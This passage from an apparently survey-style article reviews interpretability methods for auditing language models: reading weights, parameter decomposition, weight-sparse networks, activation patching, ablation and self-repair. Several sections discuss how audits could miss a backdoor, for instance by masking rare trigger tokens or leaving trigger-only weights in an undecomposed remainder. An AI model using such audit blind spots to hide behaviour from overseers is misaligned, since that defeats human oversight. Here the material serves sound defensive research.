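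A neuron's output weights also don't show the contexts in which it activates. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) used output weights to find neurons in GPT-2 Large that each promote a particular token, then ran prompts to see which heads activated them. One neuron promotes "number". One head activates it in phrases such as "debuted at number one", and another for phone and passport numbers. GPT-4's explanations of when heads became active predicted new cases only slightly better than guessing, with an average score of 0.575 compared with about 0.5.

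### What the readings have found that matters for safety

None of these case studies identified a head or neuron responsible for a dangerous capability or a harmful disposition. The functions they named are mostly small steps in producing text, such as copying words, suppressing repeats, recalling capitals and forming past tenses. Copying has the clearest practical use. *ReDeEP* includes copying scores in a detector of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. However, the weights only help to choose which heads to examine, and detecting a hallucination still requires an answer the model has generated.

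One of the example neurons that Avrahamy and colleagues list looks more relevant. Its input channels include "instructions", "loyalty" and "control", and its output channels include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". The researchers do not claim that it is an obedience neuron, and they did not test whether it affects how readily the model follows harmful instructions. A neuron that helps the model write about soldiers or monks could have the same word lists.

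ROTATE would need a change before anyone used it to look for backdoors. Its search tends to get stuck on glitch tokens, which hardly appeared in training and have embeddings of extreme size, so Avrahamy and colleagues mask them from the start. Masking makes sense for describing ordinary neurons, but a rare token is also a convenient backdoor trigger, and an auditor who masks all such tokens could hide the trigger.

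An auditor might be able to use MAPS to look for dangerous knowledge, by listing hazardous substances with their precursors and scoring every head on the list. Nobody in these studies tried this, and the results on harmless facts are mixed. The weights predicted behaviour well for capitals (0.85) but much less well for companies' products (0.46). MAPS also has to express a relation through pairs of single tokens, and many technical names are longer than one token. Even a strong score would show only that a head links the words, not that the model could guide someone through a synthesis.

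Dispositions such as flattery are even harder to detect with these methods. Flattery can't be reduced to a list of source and target tokens, because a model may write "you're right" both when it is flattering a user and when the user is right. The difference lies in the circumstances in which the model writes the phrase, which a head's output-value matrix doesn't capture.

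## Studies that split weights into simpler mechanisms

The transformer's designers chose heads and neurons as units, but training doesn't force a model to keep one job in each. A neuron can do two unrelated jobs, like the Gemma neuron that responds both to minus signs and to phrases with "until". Several heads can also share one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studies a four-layer language model in which one pattern in the query weights and another in the key weights together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both patterns span the heads of their layer, so an auditor who read those heads one at a time would see only fragments of the behaviour.

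In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a different unit of analysis, which they call a mechanism. They write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. Each mechanism is another list of the same length, and the mechanisms add up to the network's list. Their example is a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers. When an input calls for that fact, changing the weights that store it changes the output. On any other input, setting those weights to zero should make no difference. Researchers call the search for such lists parameter decomposition.

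### Interference weights

Superposition is another obstacle to reading weights directly, because it creates connections between features that serve no purpose. Researchers call these interference weights, and Chris Olah, Nicholas Turner and Tom Conerly wrote a note about them in July 2025. A toy network that Braun and colleagues used as a test case shows how they arise:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of five features, few of which are present at once. W compresses them into two numbers, Wᵀ expands those back into five, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training the network to reproduce its input can place the five columns of W, one per feature, at the corners of a regular pentagon.

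Suppose each column of W has length 1.203 and each entry of b is −0.447. Every diagonal entry of WᵀW is then 1.447, the entries that link neighbouring corners are 0.447, and the rest are −1.171. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The other two outputs would be negative, but ReLU sets them to zero, so the network reproduces its input exactly. In this matrix, 20 of the 25 entries are interference, but someone reading it alone would conclude that feature 1 promotes features 2 and 5 and suppresses features 3 and 4.

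Interference does cause errors on unusual inputs. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their outputs fall to zero, while feature 2, which is absent, gets an output of 0.447. This mistake adds little to the training loss because such pairs hardly ever occur in training. An auditor who treats interference weights as meaningful connections will therefore misread how the network works, but ignoring them would mean missing some of its errors.

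When only feature 1 is present, deleting the other four columns of W removes all the interference and leaves every output unchanged. This works for one input at a time, because the columns that can be deleted depend on which features are present. Parameter decomposition is meant to find parts of the weights that behave like these columns in networks where nobody knows those parts in advance.

### How the parts are trained

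Many sets of parts add up to the same weights. Listing a network neuron by neuron, for example, describes it perfectly, but the list is long and its entries are polysemantic. Braun and colleagues therefore ask for parts that add up to the original weights, that are individually simple, and of which the network needs only a few on any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts from random parts P_c and adjusts them to reduce three losses:

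- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the parts.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original network's output on an input and the output from only the k parts that matter most for it.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the parts in use, with p between 0 and 1.

The simplicity loss is lower for matrices that act along fewer directions. With p = 0.5, the loss is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and 1.68 for one of the same overall size with singular values 0.707 and 0.707. Faithfulness is stricter here than for circuits, which only have to behave like the full model. These parts must add up to the model's actual weights, so different weights that give the same outputs don't qualify.

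The method recovered the five columns of the pentagon network, but at only about 0.9 of their true length. It was hard to use on larger networks because each part takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess k, the number of parts in use, before knowing what the parts are. The method chooses the k parts by estimating each part's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

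Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) changed all three in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their parts are rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector U_c and a row vector V_cᵀ. V_c is the direction the part reads from, and U_c is the direction it writes to. For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, storing such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.36 million. A small network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every part on every input, so researchers don't have to choose k.

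To test these predictions, the method shrinks the parts by random amounts and checks whether the output changes. It multiplies each part by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can end up anywhere from absent to complete, and the output should stay the same in every case. The full loss is

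L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_reconstruction + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ |g_c|^p

The reconstruction term measures how much the output changes when the method shrinks parts throughout the network, and the layerwise term does the same for one matrix at a time. The last term penalises importance because the small network could otherwise avoid error by marking every part as essential.

On the pentagon network, the researchers allowed 20 parts. Five matched the columns of W almost exactly, in both length and direction, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both methods split its input weights into 100 parts, one per function. For the output weights, the older method found about 100 parts, whereas the new one found 50 that always act together, in effect a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the older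 method's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen, though they say they did not know beforehand which answer to expect. The new method also splits the output weights into roughly one part per function if β₃ is too high. The number of mechanisms an auditor finds can therefore depend on the settings, even in a toy network.

### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. Its main change is adding an adversary to the random shrinking. For each input, an optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose shrinking most damages the output, and training then reduces that damage.

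The output must still match the original network's when any combination of the unneeded parts switches back on. Without this requirement, a decomposition could consist of one part for each training input, built to give the right output for that input alone. Only one part would be needed at a time and every output would match, but the parts would form a lookup table that doesn't show how the network works. The new loss has five terms: damage from the adversary, damage from random shrinking, total importance, a penalty on parts that are needed often, and the size of whatever remains of the weights after subtracting all the parts.

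The researchers split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needs 205 of these at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicts text when the parts replace its weights, without the leftover from the original weights. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which it had the same loss.

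| Weights in use | Loss on new text | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The differences in loss are small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of compute. Using only the parts it needs, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. The only comparable figure the paper cites is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas here the parts replace nearly the whole model.

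The decomposition is less robust against a determined adversary. The paper measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of the parts labelled unneeded, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. The right combination of these parts can therefore still change the output drastically. The paper does not aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference in circuits that play almost no role in normal use. It gives no firm answer on how much robustness is enough.

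A short explanation of a model's prediction can mislead. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction and found six. Four carry the information that the princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the complete model. But when an adversary can partly restore the other parts, it falls below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand the adversary has 150 parts, and even then the probability falls to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't include how the model suppresses other words.

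There is some evidence that the parts belong to the model and are not products of the method. When the researchers varied the maximum number of parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, produced more features whenever they were allowed more.

The researchers also changed the model by hand to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They edited one part that becomes active at the start of emoticons, changing the direction it writes to. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked this task because the relevant parts were unusually easy to isolate.

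### What can be read without more data

Finding the parts is not static inspection. Every version of the method runs the model on a large collection of text, compares outputs or activations, and adjusts the parts to match. Once the parts exist, however, an auditor can read them as weights. In attention, for example, the query-key matrix becomes a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. The strength of a pair in a particular head is, apart from its sign,

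‖V_Q‖ (U_Qᵀ R_τ U_K) ‖V_K‖

where R_τ is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply at a distance of τ tokens. The second attention layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, so an auditor has 720 pairs to examine for each head and distance, instead of a table with 2.5 billion entries. One strong pair joins a query part for forms of "to be" with a key part for the word "it". It helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is", but it also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Even this reading isn't purely static, since the sign of each pair's effect comes from the average activation of its parts on real text.

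The dependence on data is a serious problem for anyone looking for a backdoor. The loss penalises every part that the model needs, and weights that act only on a secret trigger are never needed on ordinary text. Those weights could end up in the leftover, or mixed into parts whose labels describe something else. None of these experiments used a poisoned model, so it isn't known whether such a leftover would look unusual.

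A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the paper's method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if all of them are used on every token. This might make it hard to isolate a disposition that affects everything a model writes.

### Tying the parts to activations

Scaling up has been difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran the adversarial method on single matrices from larger models, and a language model had little success interpreting the resulting parts. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which of the many possible decompositions is right, and that a deep model's final output is too far from any one matrix to guide the search for its parts.

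Their September 2026 method therefore learns the parts together with a set of features of the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder would. Each part is paired with one feature and switches on only when that feature is present. The loss has three terms:

L = L_internal + λ₁ L_activation + λ₂ L_sparsity

The internal term compares the output of the active parts with the output of the original matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. The activation term requires the features to reconstruct the residual stream, and the sparsity term keeps few of them active. The researchers usually replaced the sparsity term with a rule that keeps an average of 32 parts active per token.

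To test whether the parts made sense, the researchers showed a language model four passages in which one part was active and a fifth in which a different part was active, then asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers reinterpret the transcoder in the table as a parameter decomposition.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
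| Tied to activations | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial with internal term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The parts were also better targets for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the parts most closely connected to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to all others, 6.7 times as much as deleting random parts. The adversarial method's figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

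GPT-2 small is the only model that Cao and colleagues decomposed throughout. Their figures for Gemma and Qwen, which have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, each cover a single matrix. They also dropped two earlier requirements because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. One was that the parts add up to the original weights, and the other was that the output hold up whichever unneeded parts are included. Without these requirements, the parts imitate what a matrix does on typical text. An auditor who studies them is therefore studying an approximation of the weights, which could behave differently from the weights on inputs unlike the two billion tokens used in training.

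For GPT-2 small, the method produced 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. Storing them takes about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices contain. The description is shorter only for a single input, on which about 32 parts per matrix are active.

Cao and colleagues used these parts to revisit a well-known circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They found parts that respond to repeated names and traced how these feed a later head, which steers the model away from the repeated name. Deleting one query part and one key part from that head largely removed its attention to the repeated name. In the eighth layer's MLP, they followed a path from a part active on NBC, ABC and Fox to one active in news contexts generally. They did not fully understand some of the parts they examined.

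### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that need no decomposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained so that most weights are exactly zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits the researchers could find were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task. Determining whether such circuits match what the full network computes requires experiments on the circuits themselves.

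An auditor usually receives a dense model that someone else trained. For that case, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes training a sparse model alongside the existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. The training requires any mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. The auditor would then study the sparse model to understand the dense one, with accuracy limited by the quality of the bridges.

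Bilinear MLPs make a layer readable by changing its arithmetic. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together, with no other non-linear step:

neuron output = (w · x)(v · x)

Multiplying out (w·x)(v·x) gives only products of pairs of inputs, so a table of coefficients describes the neuron completely. With w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the output is x₁² − x₂². It rises with the size of the first input and falls with the size of the second, and the two inputs don't interact. Adding up the tables of all the neurons, weighted by how much each contributes to a chosen output, gives one table for the layer's effect on that output. The eigenvectors of this table show which input patterns matter most. This works well for one layer, but each additional layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together, and the tables soon become too large to read.

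### Explaining weights one at a time

In a sparse network, each nonzero weight might have a function that a person could describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights sampled from the MLP layers of four small models. One was a sparse model trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two others, one sparse and one dense, shared an architecture and were trained on simple stories. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

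They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one function returned true whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned true, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They called this share the recovery. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function returned false, and called that share the inverse. The score is

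score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, the inverse is 0.1, and the function scores 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and returned true on no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes a function that is always true, which would have a recovery of 1 but explain nothing.

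Choosing the best of 100 guesses makes lucky matches likely, so the researchers retested each winning function on new text. In the strictest test, the function's average score had to pass reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
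| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed the strict test, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. If about 98% of the sparse model's MLP weights are zero, as in the model overall, the dense model has more explainable weights in total, but they are scattered among far more unexplained ones.

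The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. The rates differed by up to 30 percentage points across four such language models, although the ranking of the models being studied stayed the same. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test.

The activations of one neuron in the Python model suggest that it detects numbers. Its input weights give more detail, as only nine are non-zero and the functions for them distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other things. But the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it does then. They also can refer only to nearby tokens, so they couldn't express a condition such as "the user seems to want reassurance", and a weight that mattered under that condition would count as uninterpretable.

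### Finding or confining a dangerous capability

The mechanisms in all these studies handle pronouns, brackets, emoticons, names and numbers, and none is a dangerous capability. In the most relevant result, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that harmful generation in large dense models depends on a compact set of weights that can be pruned away. They found those weights by starting from the harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could find them without already knowing what to look for.

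Decomposition would take less compute if it were applied only to the weight changes from fine-tuning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests this, and Cao and colleagues propose something similar, but neither paper tries it. Finding the parts would still require data on which the new behaviour appears.

Developers can also try to decide in advance where a capability will be stored. In gradient routing, the developer labels training text on a hazardous subject and reserves a block of weights for it. Training on the labeled text updates only those weights, so deleting the block afterward should remove the model's knowledge of the subject. Selective gradient masking is a variant of this method.

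The other weights can still learn the capability if some hazardous text is unlabelled, because that text trains them in the usual way. Confining the capability can also reduce general performance, because the other weights don't learn from the ordinary facts and grammar in the labelled text. An auditor would know which weights to examine, but would have to run the model without them to check whether the capability was gone.

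## Experiments that run a layer or circuit on its own

A component's weights determine what it does with its inputs, but they don't show what those inputs mean. Suppose one early component writes a = 1 into the residual stream if word x is in the text and a = 0 if it isn't, and another writes b = 1 or b = 0 in the same way for word y. A later neuron reads both and computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

A ReLU neuron with input weights of 1 for the words x and y and a bias of −1 outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both words occur and 0 otherwise. The weights and bias would be the same whether x and y were "peanut" and "butter" or the two halves of a backdoor trigger. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to find out what the earlier components write.

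Running the neuron alone on made-up inputs can mislead an auditor. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 gives an output of 1, so the neuron appears to respond to x alone, but a never equals 2 in this model. Most experiments on components therefore use values from real runs.

### What to put in place of a missing value

In activation patching, researchers copy one component's output from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores a component's output from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place of the component's own. If the completion is still "Paris", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

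Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can't do without it. Later layers still need a vector as input, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. The usual choices are zeros, the component's average output over a set of texts, and its output on another input (resample ablation).

The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose word y occurs in half of all texts, and an auditor replaces b to see how the two-word neuron responds to x.

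| Replacement for b | Output when x is present | Output when x is absent | What the neuron seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Average value, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Detect x weakly |
| Value from a text with y | 1 | 0 | Detect x |
| Value from a text without y | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

No single row reveals that the neuron requires both words. The auditor would have to vary a and b together.

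The same problem affects published circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six ways in which ablation experiments differ and re-examined three circuits from earlier studies. The circuits' scores depended heavily on these choices, partly, they explain, because the values that replace activations outside the circuit help define its task. For example, if those values are zeros, a circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence must also detect that the sentence calls for a name. Averages over similar sentences already contain that information, unlike averages over general web text, so with them the circuit only has to choose between names.

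*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. The measured damage is then less likely to come from a disruptive replacement value. The method also produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences and set three tests for an extracted circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F a score on the task, such as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. M \ K is the model with the set of components K ablated.

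- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit scores about as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated.
- **Completeness:** |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. Removing the same components from the model and the circuit has about the same effect on both.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Every component makes a difference in at least one situation.

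Suppose a model has two heads, and either one alone can produce the right answer and score 1. A circuit containing only the first head also scores 1, so it is faithful, but it is incomplete because removing that head leaves the model's score at 1 and lowers the circuit's to 0. A circuit with both heads passes all three tests. The second head counts as necessary because removing it lowers the score once the first is gone.

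Completeness is hard to check in full. A circuit of 45 components has about 35 trillion subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried these methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads in each. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions, particularly how it gets from the correct answer to that answer's letter. Smaller models couldn't do this. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options.

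The researchers first measured each component's average direct effect over 128 questions. A component's direct effect is how much its output raises the correct letter's logit without passing through any later component. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from a second question. The model gave the second question's answer, with most of its normal accuracy. The 45 components are therefore enough to turn a known answer into a letter. The experiment doesn't show that they can find the answer, because the copied outputs already contained the results of earlier layers' work. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of the circuit and can miss what comes before it.

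The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. The researchers compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represented an item's position in a list, so the heads would look for, say, the third item. To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

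Lieberum and colleagues' explanation therefore worked well on the questions they used to find it but only partly on slightly different ones. An auditor whose explanation of a model's refusals is based on one set of harmful requests could have the same problem with requests phrased another way.

### Components with several jobs

Some components appear to have different jobs only because researchers studied them on a narrow set of inputs. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Other heads seemed to do this only after researchers ablated the name movers, so researchers called them backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that on more general text, some of these backup heads also copy names when nothing has been ablated.

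In another experiment, the backup heads received the residual stream vector that the name movers read, and they began moving names. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and that the backups usually receive a version in which the name has already been moved. But the experiment also skips every layer between the two groups, so it changes more than whether the name has already been moved.

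In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of one attention head and added it to the vector the head reads. The head then did less to raise the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the head writes a signal that its task is complete.

A weight can also contribute differently to several circuits, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not start from a single task. Auditors also have to choose whether to start from one. A head they identify as part of a harmful behaviour may also contribute to harmless behaviour that their test prompts don't trigger, and deleting the head would damage both.

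### Layers that compensate for a missing part

A component can be important even if removing it changes little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. Then they measured how much the direct effects of later layers changed.

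In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled out this cause in their model, which was trained without dropout.

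Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads, using ordinary text in place of factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

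Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly between tokens. In some cases, later components more than made up for the missing head, and the model's prediction improved.

Normalisation partly explains why removing a head can lower the correct token's logit by less than the head contributed. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream vector shorter, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head increases the scaling by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they say the figure is only a rough guide.

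The size of this effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the model scaled up the remaining vector 100% of the time when the output was replaced with zeros, 98.75% with averages and 90.66% with outputs from other text. For another head, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to raise it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the scaling fixed. They also warn that ablation can put a model into states that no real input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

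They argue that searches for circuits can still work because compensation is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones should still stand out. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded, and compensation can be complete on a narrow set of prompts.

If an auditor deletes a component and a harmful behaviour doesn't change, the component may have had nothing to do with the behaviour, or other components may have compensated for its loss. None of these experiments involved a harmful behaviour, so they don't show how often a model would compensate for losing a component that contributes to one.

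### Interventions that use dormant pathways

Patching a whole component may change many things at once, so researchers often patch a single direction within it. They write the component's output as a vector h and choose a direction v of length 1. To copy the value along v from input A into a run on input B, they compute

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Distributed alignment search uses training to find a direction v in a model's activations. It looks for the v that, when the activation's component along v is replaced with its value from another input, best makes the model answer as if it had received that input. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this can succeed even though v doesn't carry the relevant information.

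The network has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only the third neuron passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, with a value of 0 for every input. Patching a run on x = 1 with values from a run on x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third neuron, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for x = 5 by using variation in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

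Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the MLP layer's output matrix maps to zero.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
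|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. The direction's connected and disconnected parts had little effect when patched separately. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the direction appears to carry information about name order in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, and further experiments on the heads that read it supported this.

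Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the test for illusions to the tiny network's third neuron, which both sides agree carries the signal. Part of that neuron's direction is also disconnected. Removing that part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly label the correct answer an illusion. Wu and colleagues also point out that the learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

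Makelov and colleagues anticipate some of this in the original paper. They admit that their labels for the tiny network's neurons are arbitrary, since choosing different axes for the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one, but they argue that such a change in a real transformer would have to mix separate components. They also defend measuring the change in preference, because several components track name order together, and one that consistently moves the model halfway towards the wrong name matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

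*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general way to judge a learned direction, by comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place. Patching the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the answer by 3 units and the whole vector moves it by 1, the rest of the vector must move it by −2. A direction can therefore look powerful because patching it alone leaves out the parts of the vector that normally counteract it.

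In six small models, patching along directions learned by distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the input sentence at one layer. These included sites where patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect. For example, in a film review containing the words "I cherished it", patching the whole vector at "cherished" at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's verdict on the film 9% as far as switching the entire input did. Patching along the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Holding later attention patterns fixed reduced that figure to 9%, so the direction had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the word.

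A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector, largely because the training objective rewards bigger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole vector's effect instead, the directions' effects stayed close to it. They recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-vector effect and attributing any excess to the objective. They also recommend not counting a site as one the network uses if the whole vector has no effect there. It is also worth repeating the measurement with attention held fixed.

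This check would catch the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, where the whole layer's effect was negative. It would miss the illusion in the tiny network, because patching the illusory direction and patching the whole vector both give 5. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one.

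### Small circuits that don't match the model

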